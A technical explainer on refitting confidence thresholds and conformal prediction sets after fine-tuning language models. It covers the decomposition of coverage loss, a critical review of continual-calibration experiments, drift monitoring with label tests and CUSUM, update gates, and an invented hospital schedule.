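A threshold needs refitting after an update even if users keep asking the same kinds of question, because the new model gives different scores to the same inputs. Suppose a system answers when its top probability is at least 0.8. On 100 medical questions, it answers 50 and gets 3 wrong. On 15 of the questions it doesn't answer, the model gives a wrong option 0.70 and the right one 0.25. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities to 0.85 and 0.10 and leaves the rest unchanged. The model's top option is still the same on every question, so its accuracy is unchanged. But the system now answers 65 questions and gets 18 wrong, which raises its selective risk from 6% to 28%.

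Conformal sets fail on the same 15 questions. If a set includes every option whose probability is at least 0.2, the right option on those questions used to be in the set and no longer is, so coverage falls by 15 percentage points.

A builder can calculate a limit on the damage without new labels by running both versions on the same inputs. The earlier bound on selective risk, r + t/c, still applies if t is the share of inputs on which the output changes, either because only one version answers or because the two give different answers. Inputs with unchanged outputs add no new errors. If the old version had a selective risk of 5% at 50% coverage, and the outputs differ on 2% of inputs, the new selective risk is at most 9%. In the example above, the outputs differ on 15% of inputs and the bound is 36%, so this check is mainly useful for small updates.

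### A changed model and changed inputs

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, split the loss of set coverage into two parts. Let C(model, inputs) be the share of true answers whose scores are within the old cut-off. Then

C(old model, old inputs) − C(new model, new inputs) = [C(old model, old inputs) − C(new model, old inputs)] + [C(new model, old inputs) − C(new model, new inputs)]

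The equation is exact because the right-hand side subtracts and adds back the same quantity. The first bracket is the coverage lost because the model changed, and the second is the coverage lost because the inputs changed. If the three coverages are 90%, 75% and 70%, the new model accounts for 15 percentage points of the loss and the new inputs for 5.

The part of the coverage loss due to the model is small if few scores lie near the cut-off. If the update moves no true answer's score by more than η, only answers that were within η of the cut-off can leave their sets. If each unit of score near the cut-off contains at most a share M of the true answers, the share that leaves is at most Mη. With M = 0.2 and η = 0.5, coverage falls by at most 10 percentage points. Shihab and colleagues replace η with a constant times the distance between the old and new weights, but nobody knows this constant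 for a large language model. It is easier to measure the loss by scoring the same labelled questions with both versions of the model.

The part due to the inputs is at most the total variation distance between the old and new data, as it is for a fixed model. This part alone can be large. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five fixed models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a target set coverage of 90%. Set coverage was 57 to 76 percentage points lower on patients from another database than on the original test data.

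Correcting for only one part can therefore be insufficient. *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which is about models that keep adapting during use, criticises an earlier correction for ignoring differences between versions of the model.

### Why refitting restores the guarantee

Refitting the threshold means keeping labelled questions from each domain out of training, scoring them again with the fine-tuned model and computing a new cut-off.

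The proof is the one for split conformal prediction, applied to the fine-tuned model. The model is a fixed function once training ends. If m held-out questions and the next question from the domain are exchangeable, and none of them influenced the model, then their m + 1 scores are exchangeable too. The proof requires nothing else, so it holds however much fine-tuning changed the model.

The same reasoning applies to a certified threshold. Given the new model, each held-out answer is independently wrong with probability equal to the new selective risk, so the builder can repeat the Clopper–Pearson test.

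The held-out questions must not influence the model, even indirectly. They do if a developer uses them to choose a checkpoint, or retrains because the model answers too few questions at the refitted threshold. The same questions can be reused for several versions if this doesn't happen, but replacing some of them at each update is safer.

### Why a pooled threshold protects only the average

Fitting one threshold to held-out questions pooled from all domains guarantees set coverage only for the mixture of domains. With five equally common domains and a 90% target, the sets may miss 10% of all true answers, and all of these misses could come from one domain. Half of that domain's sets would then miss the true answer. In general, with K equally common domains and a permitted miss rate of α, a single domain can have a miss rate of up to Kα.

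The same problem affects selective risk. If a system answers equal numbers of medical and legal questions, with error rates of 2% on medical questions and 18% on legal ones, its overall selective risk is 10%. Setting a separate threshold for each domain avoids this problem, as it does for known groups under a fixed model.

### The fine-tuning experiments

Shihab and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with LoRA on sequences of tasks, and after each task tested the model on the earlier ones. Seven of the sequences consist of classification or multiple-choice tasks. These include the standard language benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE, shifts from general questions to law and to medicine, and a mixture of several shifts. The table gives the percentage points lost by the end of a sequence, averaged over these seven.

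| Model | Accuracy lost | Set coverage lost, old thresholds | Set coverage lost, refitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 8.1 | 20.7 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.1 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3 1B | 5.4 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4 | 22.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 | 24.6 | 1.4 |

In the published averages, set coverage fell by 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4. After refitting on 200 examples per task, the loss of set coverage was 1.5 points. Averaging the individual results gives slightly different figures, 5.6 for accuracy and 1.4 for set coverage after refitting. Among the sequences, the gap between the loss of coverage and the loss of accuracy was largest for Llama-3 8B on GLUE, where set coverage fell from 92% to 61% and accuracy fell by three points.

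On the mixed sequence, they also compared several ways to repair the thresholds of Llama-3 8B:

| Repair | Set coverage lost |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 |
| One threshold fitted on the latest task | 12.8 |
| A new temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold fitted on all tasks pooled | 5.6 |
| A threshold for each task, 200 examples each | 1.8 |
| A threshold for each task, 1,000 fresh examples each | 1.1 |

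Training methods that preserve accuracy helped much less. Mixing examples from earlier tasks into the training data reduced the accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.7, but the model still lost 22.8 points of set coverage.

### Testing the claims

The paper's most striking example is Pythia-1.4B on MNLI, a three-option task about whether one sentence follows from another. After the model was fine-tuned on film-review sentiment, its set coverage on MNLI fell 53 points, from 87% to 34%, while its accuracy changed by two points. But the model's accuracy started at 30%, about the same as guessing, so it had little room to fall. Before fine-tuning, its sets must have listed nearly every option to contain the right answer 87% of the time. Sentiment training probably concentrated the probability on one option, which left sets of about one option each that were right about as often as a guess. The model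 also started at or below chance on two of the other GLUE tasks, QNLI (39%) and RTE (49%).

The detailed results for this sequence also conflict with the summary figures. Averaged over the six tasks, set coverage was 90% before fine-tuning, 67% after the first task and 93% after the last. In the summary, however, the same model shows a loss of 15 points at the end of the same sequence. The summary averages three runs and the detailed results come from one, but the paper's typical standard deviations of 1 to 3 points are too small for this to explain the difference.

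In one table, the refitting method has an accuracy loss of 1.9 points on the mixed sequence, compared with 8.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. The 1.9 must be a mistake or come from a different training method, because changing a threshold cannot change the model's preferred answers, and the loss in another table is 8 points for the same model and sequence after refitting.

The small loss remaining after refitting probably reflects random variation between calibration sets. The proof guarantees an average set coverage of at least 90%, so the figures are likely average distances from 90% in either direction. With 200 calibration examples, set coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, which gives an average distance of about 1.7 points. If this explanation is right, refitting worked as the theory predicts and there was no systematic loss.

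Shihab and colleagues also offer evidence for the cause. In the Pythia GLUE runs, the largest change in the cumulative distribution of scores explained 89% of the variance in lost set coverage, while the change in accuracy explained 18%. The 89% is weaker evidence than it looks because set coverage is the value of that distribution at the threshold, so the change there is bound to be related to the largest change anywhere in the distribution.

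The legal and medical results are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how set coverage was measured on SQuAD. Both sequences start with SQuAD and then move to a multiple-choice test, so SQuAD is the only earlier task on which thresholds could become outdated. Its answers are passages of text, so there is no fixed list of options from which to build a set.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The advice to refit is sound because the proofs for it don't depend on these experiments, but the claim that set coverage falls several times as fast as accuracy needs better evidence. The experiments also measure only prediction sets, so they don't show how much the selective risk of a stale threshold typically rises.

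#### An earlier version of the idea

Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024) had already proposed recalibrating on stored examples from earlier tasks in *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*. Working with image classifiers and a model that predicts actions in Atari games, they fitted a temperature or similar correction after each task, using validation data from that task and stored validation data from earlier ones. They report large improvements over calibrating on the current task alone, but the method has the same weakness as a pooled threshold because it fits one correction to all tasks.

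Temperature scaling doesn't change a finished model's answers, but it may lower accuracy if the temperature stays in place while the model trains on the next task, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments. On a sequence of tasks built from CIFAR-100, a model that also trained on stored examples reached a final accuracy of 40% without temperature scaling, 23% with it, and 15% with a temperature fitted on both old and new data. The results varied a lot between runs, and accuracy improved for some other combinations. It seems safer to remove the temperature before further training and fit a new one afterwards.

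#### When labels are missing

Refitting requires labelled questions from every domain in use. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) instead treats the model's own predictions as the true labels and gives a guarantee that depends on the model's accuracy. If the prediction sets contain the model's answer 90% of the time and that answer is right 75% of the time, the sets are guaranteed to contain the true answer only 65% of the time. The builder also needs to know the model's accuracy in the new domain, which normally requires labels. The approach can't certify selective risk, because it counts every prediction as right.

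### When the mix of domains is unknown

A model may have been fine-tuned on several domains and then receive an unlabelled mixture of questions from them. Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, estimate the proportions and refit for that mixture:

1. Keep labelled questions from each domain out of training. Turn some of them into embeddings and average these to get a centre for each domain.
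2. Assign every other held-out question and every new question to the nearest centre.
3. Use the held-out questions to measure how often each domain's questions land at each centre, and correct the new counts for these mistakes.
4. Weight the calibration questions to match the corrected proportions.

The correction in step 3 is the calculation used earlier to estimate class frequencies, with domains in place of classes.

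To build a prediction set, the system samples several answers to a question and groups similar ones. It may refuse to answer if the samples are spread over many groups, or it may add "can't answer" to the set. The coverage guarantee counts "can't answer" as the right answer when none of the sampled answers is correct, so the share of sets that contain the true answer can be below 90% even when set coverage is 90%.

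Zhou and Cheng tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, HotpotQA and MMLU, each divided into three to five domains. Without reweighting, set coverage on TriviaQA was too low when hard entertainment questions dominated the test and too high when easier geography questions did. Reweighting brought coverage close to the target in both cases. The estimated number of questions per domain was within 11% of the true number on TriviaQA, but up to 24% off on HotpotQA, where the domains overlap.

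The sets were often too large to be useful. With Llama-3.1-8B and mostly entertainment questions, a set contained an average of 10.5 answers at a 95% target and 1.7 at a 75% target.

This method is designed to maintain coverage over the mixture as a whole, not within each domain. It can estimate the shares of known domains only, and it assigns a question from a new field to the nearest known centre. The system also has to sample new answers to every calibration question after each update. Zhou and Cheng claim exact coverage with finite data, but in their appendix they argue only for coverage in the limit of large samples. Their weighted cut-off also omits the new input's own weight, which the proof for weighted conformal prediction requires.

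### Monitoring a system in use

A threshold refitted before release can still fail later if the inputs change. A practical routine is to:

1. compare the frequencies of the predicted labels with those on reference data
2. track confidence and the distance of inputs from the reference data
3. label a random sample of questions
4. raise the threshold, or stop answering the affected questions, after an alarm
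5. refit the threshold once there are enough labels from the new source

Saeed and colleagues tested the first two steps on simulated streams. Each stream had 200 familiar items, then 200 more, of which 25%, 50% or 100% came from a shifted source.

Saeed and colleagues' label test counts the model's predictions in a window of 50 items and computes Σ (observed − expected)² / expected. If four news topics are usually equally common, the expected count for each is 12.5. A window with counts of 30, 10, 5 and 5 then gives a statistic of 34. A single window exceeds 7.8 by chance only 5% of the time. Because a stream contains many windows, they set the alarm level by simulation, aiming for at most one false alarm in 20 unshifted streams.

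For confidence and distance, they used CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until the total is large enough to trigger an alarm. The running total is usually S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + z_i − k), where z_i is how many standard deviations a signal is from normal in the worrying direction and k is a small allowance. With k = 0.5, a signal that averages 1.5 standard deviations from normal adds about 1 per item, so the total reaches an alarm level of 10 after about ten items.

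The table gives the percentage of fully shifted streams that each detector caught. The result for the smaller Qwen3 model is before the slash, and the result for the larger one is after it.

| Signal | New task | Requests outside the listed options | Changed class frequencies | Altered options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 98 / 97 | 98 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 8 | 2 / 5 |
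| Input distance | 97 / 98 | 98 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 6 / 5 |
| Learned risk score | 99 / 97 | 100 / 98 | 0 / 0 | 36 / 20 | 7 / 3 |
| Predicted labels | 97 / 94 | 94 / 98 | 95 / 99 | 70 / 64 | 6 / 10 |

Only the label test detected changed class frequencies, after about 36 items on average. The other signals did not change because each news story still resembled earlier ones and the model was as confident as before. When only half of the later items came from the shifted source, the label test still detected the change in 80% of streams with the smaller model and 86% with the larger.

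The 10% false-alarm rate comes from only 50 streams. If the true rate were 5%, five or more false alarms in 50 would still occur about one time in ten. A bigger practical problem is that a real service keeps running past 400 items. If it receives 4,000 questions a day, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate per 400 items raises a false alarm about every other day. The builder should set the alarm level for the actual volume.

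The reference values also become outdated when the model changes. A new version may assign different confidence scores and labels to the same inputs, so the update itself may trigger an alarm unless the builder recomputes the reference values.

#### What only labels can reveal

An alarm doesn't always mean that errors have increased. When some news topics became 100 times as common as others, the smaller fine-tuned model was right 89.0% of the time, compared with 78.5% on the usual mix of tasks. The larger model's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 87.4%. An increase in errors that triggers no alarm is more serious. If a new treatment guideline changes the right answer to familiar questions, neither the inputs nor the predictions change, so no unlabelled signal can detect the problem.

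A small labelled sample can detect a large rise in errors. Suppose staff check 50 released answers and investigate if six or more are wrong. They would investigate about 4% of the time if the true selective risk were 5%, and 95% of the time if it were 20%. To refit the threshold, they also need labels for withheld answers, since a lower threshold would release some of those.

#### Tightening the threshold after an alarm

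After an alarm, Saeed and colleagues' system applied the stricter of its two certified thresholds to every input, including familiar ones. They compared it, at a target of 10%, with the simple error predictor, which kept the same threshold.

| Stream switches to | Model | Coverage, without and with switch | Selective risk, without and with switch | Streams above target, without and with switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
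| MMLU | 0.6B | 18% / 9% | 27.3% / 9.9% | 98% / 44% |
| MMLU | 4B | 67% / 59% | 16.0% / 12.5% | 100% / 84% |
| News, very uneven topics | 4B | 94% / 86% | 8.6% / 5.5% | 20% / 0% |
| Virtual-assistant requests | 0.6B | 14% / 5% | 7.2% / 8.6% | 20% / 38% |

The system with the switch usually made fewer errors, but on MMLU it still exceeded the target in many streams. On the virtual-assistant requests, it answered fewer and did worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the alarm's effect, because the two systems also used different confidence scores and starting thresholds. Raising the threshold is a temporary measure until labels arrive.

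### Deciding whether to accept an update

Once the developer has labelled data from the new source, they can fine-tune the model on it. Saeed and colleagues train on 300 new examples together with stored examples from earlier tasks, then compare the old and new models on 80 other new examples. A gate accepts the update only if the new model does better on those 80 examples (sign test, p < 0.10) and accuracy on the earlier tasks falls by at most five points.

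The sign test counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose the new version is right on 12 questions that the old one missed, and wrong on 6 that the old one got right. Accuracy has risen by 7.5 points, but two equally good versions would produce a split at least this favourable 12% of the time, so the gate rejects the update. With four times as many questions in the same proportions, the probability would be below 1%.

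This happened to the larger Qwen3 model. The gate rejected updates on financial tweets in all three runs, despite gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points, and the model finished with an average accuracy of 79.9%, compared with 80.3–81.2% for five methods that always updated. The smaller model had larger gains, and the gate accepted every useful update. It finished at 70.5%, compared with 66.3–68.1% for the other methods. Most of that advantage came from how the model was trained, since removing the gate lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and removing the stored examples lowered it by 4.8. On both models, the gate correctly rejected updates in a control stage where the data had not changed.

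The gate checks accuracy but not confidence, so an update can pass even if the model's confidence scores become worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. A developer could also limit how much AURC may rise on each earlier domain.

#### Refitted thresholds for selective risk

After these updates, Saeed and colleagues certified a threshold for each task on 160 held-out items, again with a 10% target. This tests selective prediction more directly than the set-coverage results do, although it covers only one run per model. A threshold certified on the original training tasks had led to no answers on the virtual-assistant requests. With the new thresholds, the smaller model answered 44.5% of these requests at a selective risk of 4.5%, and the larger model answered 67% at a selective risk of 3.5%.

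On financial tweets, the smaller model answered 1.2% of inputs and got 2 of 5 wrong (40%), and the larger answered 7.3% and got 6 of 22 wrong (27%). These samples are small, but the results are still odd. Certifying a 10% error target takes at least 22 error-free answers, and a threshold that lets through 1.2% of inputs would answer about two of the 160 held-out items, too few to certify it. Probably no threshold passed for tweets, and the system mistook a few tweets for another task with a looser threshold. A separate guarantee for each domain depends on the system matching each question to the right domain.

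### A worked schedule

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model with LoRA to answer staff questions about medicine, and staff later start asking it about consent and liability. The hospital wants a selective risk of at most 10% in each field. It allows an overall failure probability of 0.1, so it uses δ = 0.05 for each field. The results in the table are invented.

| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
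| Before release | Certify a threshold on 400 held-out medical questions | At 0.85, 18 of 280 answers are wrong (6.4%), which passes |
| Week 6 | Compare question topics and input distances with the reference data | Alarm; staff read the unusual questions and find that they are legal |
| Same day | Send questions that look legal to a lawyer | Legal coverage is zero |
| Weeks 6–9 | Label a random sample of 200 legal questions | At 0.85, 36 of 120 answers are wrong (30%) |
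| Week 9 | Certify a legal threshold for the current model | At 0.97, 1 of 50 answers is wrong, which passes; legal coverage is 25% |
| Week 12 | Fine-tune on other legal questions mixed with medical ones | Version 2 |
| Week 12 | Compare the versions on 300 further legal questions and 300 medical ones | Version 2 gains 60 legal answers and loses 30; medical accuracy falls by one point |
| Week 13 | Score the held-out medical questions again | At 0.85, 36 of 330 answers are wrong (10.9%); at 0.93, 17 of 290 are wrong, which passes |
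| Week 13 | Score the 200 labelled legal questions again | At 0.90, 5 of 110 answers are wrong, which passes; legal coverage is 55% |
| From week 14 | Reset the monitors and check 50 released answers per field each month | Investigate if six or more are wrong |

To estimate the share of legal questions in week 6, the hospital compares each question with medical and legal examples. Suppose 95% of medical questions and 10% of legal questions are closer to the medical examples, and 78% of all questions in week 6 are closer to them. If q is the share of legal questions, then 0.95(1 − q) + 0.10q = 0.78, so q = 0.2.

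Checking only the overall error rate could have missed the problem. If 10% of questions had been about law, the overall selective risk under the old threshold would have been 8.5%, within the target, even though 30% of the answers to those questions would have been wrong.

Between weeks 6 and 9, the 10% of legal questions that look medical still reach the model. Given the figures above, they raise the selective risk among questions treated as medical from 6.4% to about 7%, which still meets the target. If legal questions became much more common or the sorting got worse, the hospital would have to recertify the medical threshold on the questions treated as medical, including the legal ones.

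The hospital could avoid part of this work by training a separate LoRA addition for legal questions and leaving the medical one alone. Medical questions would then go to the same model as before, so the medical threshold would not need refitting. The hospital would need to certify only the legal threshold. However, a question sent to the wrong addition would be answered by a model that nobody had tested in that field.
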